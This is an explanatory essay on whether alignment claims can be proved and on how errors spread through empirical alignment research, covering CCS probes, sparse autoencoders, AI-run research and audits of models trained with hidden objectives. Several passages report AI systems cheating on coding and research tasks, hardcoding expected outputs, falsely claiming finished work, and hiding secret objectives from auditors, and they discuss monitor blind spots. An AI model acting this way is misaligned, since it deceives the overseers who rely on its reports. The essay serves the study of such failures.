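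In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use a default action instead. They consider a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, but treatment 2 harms the 10 per cent of all patients who die from it and would have lived untreated. The definition by Beckers and colleagues allows comparison with any available alternative, so treatment 1 harmed a patient who died after it but would have survived treatment 2. A medical AI that always chose treatment 1 would therefore be harmful by this definition but not by that of Richens and colleagues.

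Richens and colleagues also object to holding facts fixed. A soldier is drowning, his officer decides not to swim out to him, and an enemy marksman shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried, a second marksman would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second marksman did not shoot, the rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues think this is wrong because the soldier would have died either way. But Batman would also have died either way, and the two cases have the same structure, in which an event leads to a death by one route and blocks another route to it.

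They also describe a pair of cases that no formula of this kind can handle without extra information. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Alice shoots Bob dead, which stops Eve from torturing him to death. Intuitively, Alice harms Bob in the first case and not in the second. But the two cases have the same equations apart from the labels, and Bob's three possible outcomes rank in the same order in both. A formula that uses only the equations and the value of each outcome must therefore give the same result for both.

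Richens and colleagues therefore let the user choose which causal routes count. Beckers and colleagues could separate the cases by choosing different defaults. Either way, someone has to supply an extra input, and people may disagree about the right one. Suppose an AI system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family may compare the outcome with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which is more accurate than doctors overall. The definition shows exactly what they disagree about, but doesn't settle the dispute.

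### Arguing that a definition is right

Even if everyone accepted one definition of deception, the claim that the definition captures the informal idea would not be an ordinary theorem. The Church–Turing thesis is the best-known claim of this type. The same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether a Lean translation is faithful.

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a formal definition of what people can calculate by following step-by-step rules. Turing's definition uses an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The two definitions looked very different but pick out the same functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, one can show that each of these functions can be computed by a step-by-step method. The Church-Turing thesis is that no other functions can be, which allows us to replace the informal idea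 with the formal one. The theorem that no algorithm can test every agent for corrigibility depends on this thesis, because the proof strictly shows only that no Turing machine can do it.

Peter Smith points out in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) that the thesis requires only that the formal and informal ideas apply to the same functions, not that they mean the same thing. Likewise, a definition of deception doesn't have to be a synonym for "deception", provided it applies to exactly the cases that are deception.

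Such a match can sometimes be argued for rigorously. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the method to a 1967 paper by the logician Georg Kreisel about valid arguments, those whose form guarantees that true premises lead to a true conclusion. For first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", the argument goes as follows:

1. If a standard proof system derives the conclusion from the premises, the argument is valid, because every rule of the system plainly preserves truth.
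2. If the argument is valid, no mathematical structure makes its premises true and its conclusion false, because that would be a counterexample.
3. If no structure does this, the proof system derives the conclusion. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

The informal idea of validity lies between two formal ones that apply to the same arguments, so it must apply to those arguments too. Only step 3 is a theorem. Steps 1 and 2 rely on informal judgement, but they are very hard to deny. *the squeezing argument in frege* (2015) describes the general method, which is to find one formal condition that is clearly sufficient for the informal idea and another that is clearly necessary, then show that the two conditions hold in exactly the same cases.

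Smith thinks people can, in a sense, informally prove the Church–Turing thesis too, but calls this a minority view. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, object that Kreisel's method does not single out one informal notion of validity. The problem would be worse for deception, because researchers already use the word to mean several things.

Nobody seems to have squeezed deception or harm in this way. For safety, however, a clearly necessary condition could be enough. If every case of deception must meet condition C, and a system provably never meets C, then the system never deceives anyone, wherever the exact boundary of deception lies. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition of intention, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect its utility. Most people would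 probably accept this condition for the informal idea of intention too. A designer who removes either link therefore rules out the intention without settling the hard cases.

Sahbane and colleagues tested this by removing S's influence on T's decision during training. In the war game, S learned to be honest. In their second game, where T has to guess a number, S could earn reward only by influencing T's guess, so it learned nothing. Removing a crude necessary condition for deception can therefore prevent honest communication too. Cutting a link to the reward also does not guarantee that a trained network has no goal of its own that depends on the outcome.

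### Facts and values

Better definitions won't turn a contingent fact into a theorem. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that two networks can do equally well on training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs. They conclude that testing is not enough and that alignment needs a mathematical theory of how data shape a network.

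One part of such a theory already exists for an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible network. Suppose it compares a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that fits the data slightly better. After n training examples,

log odds of the simple solution ≈ (difference in complexity) × log n − (difference in error) × n.

If the difference in complexity is 10 and the difference in error is 0.001, the first term is larger until n reaches about 117,000. Until then, the learner favours the misaligned solution even though the aligned one fits the data better. The formula is a theorem under certain technical conditions, apart from smaller terms omitted here. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that real training does not necessarily find the most probable network, so researchers still have to train networks and check which solution they reach. The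 complexity and error of next year's models also depend on data that nobody has collected yet.

Value judgements also remain after everything else has been formalized. Richens and colleagues score an action by its usual utility minus w times the harm it does, where w expresses how much worse it is to cause harm than to fail to benefit. Suppose an improved treatment 2 cures 85 per cent of patients and kills 15 per cent. It saves more lives than treatment 1 but kills 7.5 per cent of patients who would have lived untreated. Treatment 1 scores higher if

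0.80 > 0.85 − 0.075w,

which means that w is above two thirds. The formula tells a hospital exactly what it has to decide, but no proof can tell it whether w should be 0.5 or 1. A limit on the risk of catastrophe is similar. A regulator can write "below one in a million a year" into a specification, and a proof might show that a system complies, but the regulator still has to choose the number.

### Does alignment need theorems?

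Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, argues that we can't reach the confidence we need without mathematical theory. Failures would be too damaging for developers to build a spaceship to Mars or a superintelligent AI by trial and error, so they will have to extrapolate from smaller experiments, and they need theory to know which extrapolations are safe. The theorems would rest on general assumptions, such as that people are approximately rational in some defined sense, rather than refer to particular datasets. Researchers could then test these assumptions and calculate how much any departure from them matters.

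Sceptics think that realistic assumptions about people and large models can't be formalized, or at least not in time. People are biased in ways that are hard to write down, and a theorem about a simplified model may not hold for a large one. On this view, any theorem researchers could prove about such systems would rest on false premises. Sceptics add that people often extrapolate successfully without theorems, for instance when they write ordinary software.

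The two sides have used bridges to argue about whether a proof can rule out a failure nobody has thought of. Some bridges have collapsed through resonance, in which small pushes at the right frequency build up into a large movement. A sceptic would say that engineers who had never seen this would have left it out of their assumptions and proved a dangerous bridge safe. Kosoy answers that a proof covering every force up to a certain size and within a certain range of frequencies rules out collapse through resonance, even if nobody has thought of it. This is a good answer for bridges, because engineers can describe the forces on a bridge with a few numbers. Nobody can yet describe in the same way what people will ask an AI system to do, or how they will react to its answers.

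Others think the main difficulty is finding the right theorem, and that proving it would be easier. They would be comfortable running an AI whose safety depended on a well-tested but unproven mathematical conjecture. Recent progress supports them. The Riemann hypothesis was stated precisely long before Claude helped to prove it. Nobody has stated as clearly what makes an AI system safe, so a model has nothing comparable to prove.

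The sceptics seem right that no theorem available today can guarantee the safety of a large language model. But their objection to assumptions applies to experiments too. A laboratory that tests a model and then releases it assumes that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests, and leaving this assumption unstated does not make it safer. Kosoy's strongest point is that people doing theory have to state their assumptions, though this doesn't show that they can prove enough in time.

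### Which "never" survives

Intention, deception and harm can be defined formally, and researchers have done so several times. Counterexamples have led to better definitions, as they do in mathematics, but the definitions are not yet good enough for people to agree on one. For harm, the theft and the shooting suggest that any satisfactory definition will need an input that somebody has to choose.

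"Never" is easier to defend for the other three kinds of claim. No proof can replace observing models that depend on choices and data from outside mathematics. Deciding whether a definition matches an informal idea will always take some judgement, although Kreisel's argument shows that this judgement can sometimes be limited to steps almost nobody would dispute. A proof can establish what level of risk is acceptable only if its premises already include a value judgement.

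A claim that is too vague to state formally now can also become precise later. Once researchers have better tests of a model's beliefs and aims, they might define scheming as intentionally giving developers a false belief about the model's aims. "This model is scheming" would then be a precise claim about a particular network, though testing it would probably take experiments.

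## How errors spread through empirical alignment research

Most claims about trained models need experiments, and an experimental finding always has some chance of being false. A researcher who builds on ten findings takes on all ten risks, even if the reasoning from them is perfect. By contrast, a mathematician can prove a theorem from ten lemmas and use it to prove another, and the last result is as certain as the first because the same kernel checks every proof.

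### Ten findings in a row

If a conclusion depends on ten findings, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. There is therefore about a 65 per cent chance that at least one is false, in which case the argument for the conclusion fails, though the conclusion may still be true.

Suppose someone checks every finding before others build on it, using a test that passes all true findings and catches 80 per cent of false ones. Of 1,000 findings, the 900 true ones pass, and so do 20 of the 100 false ones. A finding that passes has a 20 in 920, or 2.2 per cent, chance of being false.

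| False findings caught | Chance that a passed finding is false | At least one of ten is false | At least one of fifty is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 20% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The 80 per cent check makes a short argument fairly safe, but not a long one. Mathematicians can build on thousands of lemmas because a proof checker misses far fewer errors, though it doesn't check modelling assumptions. If someone applies ten theorems to a real system, and each depends on a different assumption with a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one assumption is false is again 65 per cent.

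### Findings that share a method

Suppose instead that all ten findings come from one method, which has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that makes every result false. The findings are then either all true or all false, so the chance that at least one is false is only 10 per cent. But repeating the experiments with the same method can't reduce that risk, because a flawed method would give the same false results again. After a hundred successful repeats the risk is still 10 per cent, about ninety times the risk that remains after the 99.9 per cent check when errors are independent.

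Real findings can fail in both ways. Repeating an experiment helps with bad luck and some coding mistakes but leaves the risk that comes from the method.

A shared flaw does more damage when researchers use several findings to back each other up. For example, a conclusion might hold as long as any one of ten findings is true, where each has a one in ten chance of being false. If the findings are independent, the probability that all ten are false is one in ten billion. If they share a method whose flaw would make them all false together, the probability is one in ten.

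Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say we start with even odds that the system is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. Ten independent results multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving a probability of scheming of about 0.1 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers therefore tell us nothing, the probability is roughly

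0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

That is about fifty times higher, although nobody has made a mistake in any of the ten papers. (The calculation assumes that the results themselves don't change our confidence in the theory.)

Two popular methods for studying the inside of language models turned out to have weaknesses that repetition would not have exposed.

### A method for finding out what a model believes

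Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to find out what a language model knows without relying on what it says, and without anyone having to supply the right answers. This would be valuable for detecting deception, especially on questions that people can't answer themselves. The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

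1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the difference between the two words themselves.
4. Train a probe, a small formula that turns the activations for a text into a probability that the text is true.

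Write p⁺ for the probability the probe gives the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the probability it gives the "No" version. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A probe that recognises true answers satisfies both conditions, and Burns and colleagues thought that few other features of a model would.

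The first results were encouraging. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with a series of wrong answers. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS was still 83.8 per cent accurate using that model's activations. The activations seemed to contain information about the correct answers that the model's own answers did not reflect.

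A year later, in December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues corrected the error in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the two conditions perfectly. For example, let the probe give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it has an odd number. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe's output is unrelated to truth.

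The theorem shows that such probes would score perfectly, but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy in telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance. In many runs, CCS instead identified the added word every time. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of judging the review. The probes seem to pick up whichever feature stands out most in the activations. On ordinary prompts that may well be the right answer, but in a model that was deceiving people it might be the false answer the model was giving them.

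Farquhar and colleagues got high accuracy with the original kind of prompt, much as Burns and colleagues had, so repeating the 2022 experiment as first designed would have appeared to confirm it. The accuracy figures were sound, but the explanation for them failed. Similarly, people misread the power-seeking theorem in 2019, although nobody found a fault in its proof.

Researchers kept working on CCS after the correction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) acknowledges that the most prominent feature left after step 3 may not be knowledge, and proposes a fix. CCS later reappeared in research by AI systems.

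### Readable features in untrained networks

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations for a piece of text. Each d is a direction that represents one feature, and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. For any one text, nearly all the z's are zero. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a concept the model has learned, such as legal language.

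An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine, so researchers use language models to grade them. One model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A model then uses only this description to predict which other texts activate the feature. The interpretability score reflects how often the predictions are right, and random guessing would score 0.5.

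In 2023 Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find readable features in a one-layer transformer. As a sensible control, they also applied the method to a network with random weights, and its features scored clearly worse. Researchers soon applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

The control had passed only on a very small network. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tried it on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). Random versions of the smallest models still scored fairly low, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew, and for the largest the results overlapped. A network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, so a high score alone can't show that an autoencoder has found learned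 concepts.

One possible explanation is that ordinary text already has the kind of structure an autoencoder is designed to find, since most words and topics are rare, and that random weights preserve this structure. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the score didn't reflect. Most features in the random networks responded to only one or a few specific tokens, whereas the later layers of trained networks had more varied features. Autoencoders may therefore still find learned concepts in trained models.

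*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one version, each direction had to stay close to a random starting point throughout training. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder. This version also did about as well as the ordinary one on a test of causal editing, which means changing features to alter one fact in a model's answers, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

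These comparisons are less damaging than they look, because directions kept "close" to their starting points could still learn a lot. Each direction had to have a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it could still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned concept at right angles to that starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduced fell to 0.58, compared with 0.85 for ordinary training, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Those two measures can therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones. A third measure, which tests whether a single feature can predict something about a text, such as its topic, failed to distinguish them at one setting, where fixed random directions and trained ones both scored 0.70.

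A test on artificial data gives stronger evidence, because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of two settings, all four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. So an autoencoder can describe a network's activations quite well with features that the network doesn't use.

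The interpretability score is still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) presents a language model designed to have readable neurons. The model scored 0.866, and an ordinary network of the same width scored 0.667. The score may be a reasonable measure of how readable the neurons are, so using it isn't necessarily a mistake. But the comparison doesn't include an untrained network of the new design, so it can't show how much of the advantage comes from training.

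When somebody disproves an assumption in Lean, one command shows whether a given theorem depends on it. Citations don't show whether a paper relies on the interpretability score or only mentions it, so anyone who wants to know which conclusions the 2025 and 2026 results undermine has to read the papers one by one.

### When AI systems do the research

In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argued that errors like these will become more dangerous as AI systems take over alignment research, even if the systems aren't sabotaging the work. They imagine a series of AI agents in which each generation helps people assess the safety of the next by estimating how likely the new agents are to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their successors. An error at one stage could therefore affect all the later ones.

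Researchers can't safely let a dangerous system misbehave, so they use proxies such as honesty tests, probes of a model's activations and experiments on weaker models. People then have to judge what the results imply about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "fuzzy" task because it has no clear standard of success. They think human judgement is systematically unreliable here, unlike in easier fuzzy tasks such as telling whether a picture contains a bus, so training AI agents on human feedback would pass on the mistakes.

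Their other main concern is how people combine the results. An assessment can be badly wrong even if every finding in it is correct as stated, as with the ten papers that share a theory. Some links between papers are easy to spot, such as a shared interpretability method, but others are not. New links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time. People could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's choice.

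Bowkis and colleagues say that debate doesn't yet solve this problem. Debate works best when a claim follows from smaller claims by deduction. The parts of a safety assessment are instead probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and nobody has a good protocol for combining them.

Other sciences have accepted false ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. Their mistake did little harm in the meantime, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI system before anyone finds the error. Charlie Griffin makes a similar point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the AI Security Institute.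 Testing a drug in a petri dish is safe but may not predict how it affects patients, while giving it to patients is informative but may kill them. Researchers who want to make AI more profitable can measure profit, but alignment may have no test that is both safe and direct.

All this would apply to human research as well. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-written research may be harder to find:

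- **Training for approval.** Developers train AI agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might save a test for scheming under the file name `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.
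- **Shared origins.** Copies of one model have the same weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume.** More papers leave reviewers less time for each and create more possible links between them.
- **Arguments beyond human understanding.** People can't find the errors in an argument they can't follow.

Training agents for approval could make the earlier arithmetic too optimistic. Suppose again that 10 per cent of findings are false and reviewers would catch 80 per cent of those. If training removes exactly the errors that reviewers would catch, only 2 per cent of the agents' findings are false, but reviewers catch none of the remaining errors. Ten findings then have an 18 per cent chance of including a false one, about the same as if the agents had never improved and reviewers had caught 80 per cent of the errors. Anyone who assumed that review still caught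 80 per cent of errors would put the chance at only about 4 per cent.

### How well the argument holds up

The alignment researcher Jan Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people need only build a trustworthy AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence directly. He says human experts will be able to read and understand what this system does, and researchers can already measure progress numerically in many areas, such as supervising strong models with weak ones. If the models lack judgement about which results matter, people could have them try many things and replicate the most interesting findings many times.

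The history of CCS partly supports this. Farquhar and colleagues used a formula from the 2022 paper in their proof, so a close reader of that paper could have found the flaw. Close reading would not have revealed the problem with the interpretability score, because the control had worked on a small network and only new experiments could show that it failed on larger ones. Replication is the weakest part of Leike's answer. It would expose results that came from luck, but CCS would have passed every replication.

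Leike acknowledges that shared errors are a concern. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice a shared error and instruct the models to avoid it. This seems reasonable for errors that people can recognise, but Bowkis and colleagues are mostly concerned with errors that people can't recognise.

Two experiments at Anthropic show what AI-run alignment research looks like. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels. If those are 60 and 80 per cent, a method that gets the strong model to 79.4 per cent scores 0.97. Two of the human researchers spent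 seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, on data about which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

The result only partly carried over to other tasks and models. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. The researchers then turned to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and tried a method that had scored 0.78 earlier. It gained half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough. Someone who had heard only about the 0.97 score could easily have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The researchers tested how far the result extended and published the disappointing answer alongside it.

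One of the agents' best methods, with a score of 0.93, uses CCS. The published description says that the probe finds an "unsupervised truth direction", more than two years after Farquhar and colleagues showed that it does not necessarily find one. The score is probably unaffected, because the researchers measured it against correct labels that the agents never saw. In effect, the agents used CCS as one component that might help, and the test showed that the method as a whole did. The error would matter if someone trusted the probe because of that description and used it where nobody has correct labels.

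Wen and colleagues also saw agents settle on the same few ideas when no one gave them a starting direction. Giving each agent a different one prevented this and improved the results, so people can reduce at least some of the overlap between copies of one model.

The second experiment provides the best evidence against the fear that automated researchers only learn to satisfy a measure. In August 2026, Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude had closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had worked with. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model,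 Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65 per cent of its gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

A method that had only exploited quirks of the original tests would probably have failed the withheld tests. But these tests are also proxies, so they can't rule out a weakness that all such tests share. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

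Claude's proposed methods also showed signs of shared habits, with 98 per cent of those on sycophancy using the same published technique. Claude Opus 4.8 checked about 1,600 transcripts of the research for cheating and found attempts in 39. Anthropic thinks this check caught most of the attempts, because the model's attempts to misbehave still tend to show in its written reasoning. If the researcher and the monitor were the same model, as this explanation suggests, they may also have had the same blind spots.

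A reader of Griffin's note replied more generally that AI has improved quickly but in small steps. If each model differs only slightly from the last, experience with today's models should remain a fairly good guide to the next ones, and developers may discover errors while they are still easy to fix. Bowkis and colleagues also assume small steps, but they worry that these don't help if nobody notices a mistake and it carries over from each assessment to the next.

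The point about combining evidence seems the strongest part of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, since it follows from the arithmetic and applies whether humans or AIs do the research. Their claim that errors will be harder to find in AI-written work is less certain. They cite many examples of bad behaviour in current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45 per cent of coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. But they also say that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present, and they give no figures for how many errors survive review in human or AI-written alignment research.

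## Checks that could do a proof checker's work for experiments

Experiments have no equivalent of a proof checker's kernel, but researchers can catch some false findings before too many others build on them. They can rerun the original code, repeat the experiment from scratch, register predictions in advance, test a method on a case with a known answer, bring in outside reviewers, or see what happens when others use the result. Each check catches some errors and misses others, and researchers have measured how well some of these checks work much more thoroughly than the rest.

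### Rerunning the original code

The easiest check is to rerun the original code with the same data and trained weights. Getting the published number again shows that it came from that code, but a bug in the code would produce the same wrong number each time.

Many papers don't release enough for this. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (*RECLAIM*, 2026) classified 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Only 33 per cent released code, data and weights. Another 44 per cent left out the weights, so a checker would have to retrain the model, and 13 per cent released no code.

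Salunkhe and colleagues then gave 100 of these papers to four AI agents. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, usually from the cheapest experiment that supports the main claim, and set how closely an agent had to match it. When authors had released everything, the best agent reproduced 14 of 34 results (41 per cent). The researchers had confirmed that the necessary files were available, and traced most failures to a small set of agent mistakes. Failed attempts used on average only 29 per cent of their computing budget, so more computing time would probably not have helped much.

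These figures probably understate what AI can do now, because none of the four agents came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Recent models get almost everything right on CORE-Bench, an older test that includes only papers whose code is known to work. Rerunning experiments is nearly a solved problem when authors leave their work in good order, but often they don't. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an attempt to replicate 18 published studies of language models. Some of the code ran, but none of the studies reproduced fully.

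### Replication by people and by AI agents

In an independent replication, someone writes new code from the paper's description. This can expose bugs in the original code, lucky results and choices the paper doesn't mention. It doesn't test the interpretation of the results, which is where CCS, the method for finding out what a model believes, went wrong.

In one long-running effort, which Salunkhe and colleagues cite, people reproduced 162 of 255 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The best AI agent in *RECLAIM* reproduced 15 per cent of the papers that had no code. An earlier test, PaperBench, gives partial credit for each piece of a replication. The best agent of early 2025 scored 21 per cent. On a subset that people also attempted, an agent scored 27 per cent and people scored 41 per cent. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later PaperBench results.

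Training can make agents better at this work. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed a results figure from a paper and gave an agent an hour to recreate it by experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary. Their agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, as its programmer. It did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60 per cent of tasks from scientific fields it had not trained on. Faraday was also more likely to implement the mechanism a paper described, while the other agents sometimes wrote the expected output directly into the code. However, the scores compare the quality of attempts and don't measure how many of the original findings held up.

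An agent's failure to reproduce a finding is weak evidence that the finding is false. Suppose 10 per cent of findings are false, and an agent reproduces 15 per cent of the true ones and 1 per cent of the false ones. A success then cuts the chance that a finding is false from 10 per cent to below 1 per cent, but a failure raises it only to about 11.5 per cent. Agents need to fail much less often on true findings before their failures can be strong evidence against a finding.

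An agent's claim of success also needs to be checked. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes an agent that claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks, but a check confirmed none of them. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore had a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, trace every reported number to the run that produced it, and gave a score of zero if the agent had copied the number from the paper. The model's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders, with an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

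### Predictions registered in advance

A researcher who tries twenty unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one. If the researcher reports only that result, readers can't tell that there were nineteen others. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publish their prediction, measure and analysis plan before they see the data.

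The best-known evidence that registering outcomes in advance matters comes from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. From about that year researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, and only 2 of the 25 trials published afterwards reported a benefit. Other changes in the same period may explain part of the drop. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for alignment research.

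Registration would not have helped with CCS if its inventors had registered only the prediction that it would beat the models' own answers, because that prediction was correct. They would have needed to register a prediction that followed from their explanation and could turn out to be false. For sparse autoencoders, such a prediction would be that features from an untrained network will score clearly lower for readability than features from a trained one, in large models as well as small ones. The 2025 experiments on untrained networks would have refuted it.

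AI agents make registration easier because they can write a plan in seconds, but they also make it less reliable because they can run the experiment first and write the plan afterwards. A laboratory that wanted to rely on registered plans would have to keep its own log of what the agent ran and when.

### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers found flaws in both methods by planting answers, using the words "Banana" and "Shed" for CCS and artificial activations for sparse autoencoders. Unlike repeating the original experiment, this kind of test can show that a method gives the wrong answer.

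The same idea can test people who look for hidden flaws in a whole model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2025 auditing game in which one team trained a language model to have a secret objective. The objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, which are networks that developers often use to score a model's responses during training. These biases favour features nobody wanted. The team also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model by talking to it, examining its internals and searching its training data.

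Three of the four teams found the objective. The team that failed had no access to the training data, which the others had relied on heavily. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 per cent. The game also can't be repeated with people who already know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that the game could be repeated. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, and another quietly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The investigator questioned a model, made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

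| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus a helper that has the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| The same, plus summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| The same, plus changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Two of these tools made the investigator perform worse. Models with altered activations often produced false confessions, which led the investigator to pursue faults that weren't there. Tools that examine a model's internals helped in some cases. When the hidden behaviour was a bias against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successes for one model from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. The text-continuation helper raised it to 15 in 16.

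### From planted flaws to natural ones

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2 per cent of the time with another that had learned it from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. If results don't carry over from one kind of planted flaw to another, we have little reason to expect them to carry over to a flaw that nobody planted.

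Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason why natural flaws may be harder to find. This kind of narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of what a network computes, whereas a flaw that emerged over all of training might be spread more widely. The investigator also knew there was something to find. However, the investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might do much better. A model with a natural flaw might also not have been trained to hide it.

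The uncertainty matters when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. If the audit would catch 58 per cent of such flaws, finding nothing reduces that chance to 4.5 per cent. If it would catch only 22.2 per cent, the chance falls to 8 per cent. Nobody knows which detection rate, if either, applies to a real model. AuditBench also can't be used to measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour.

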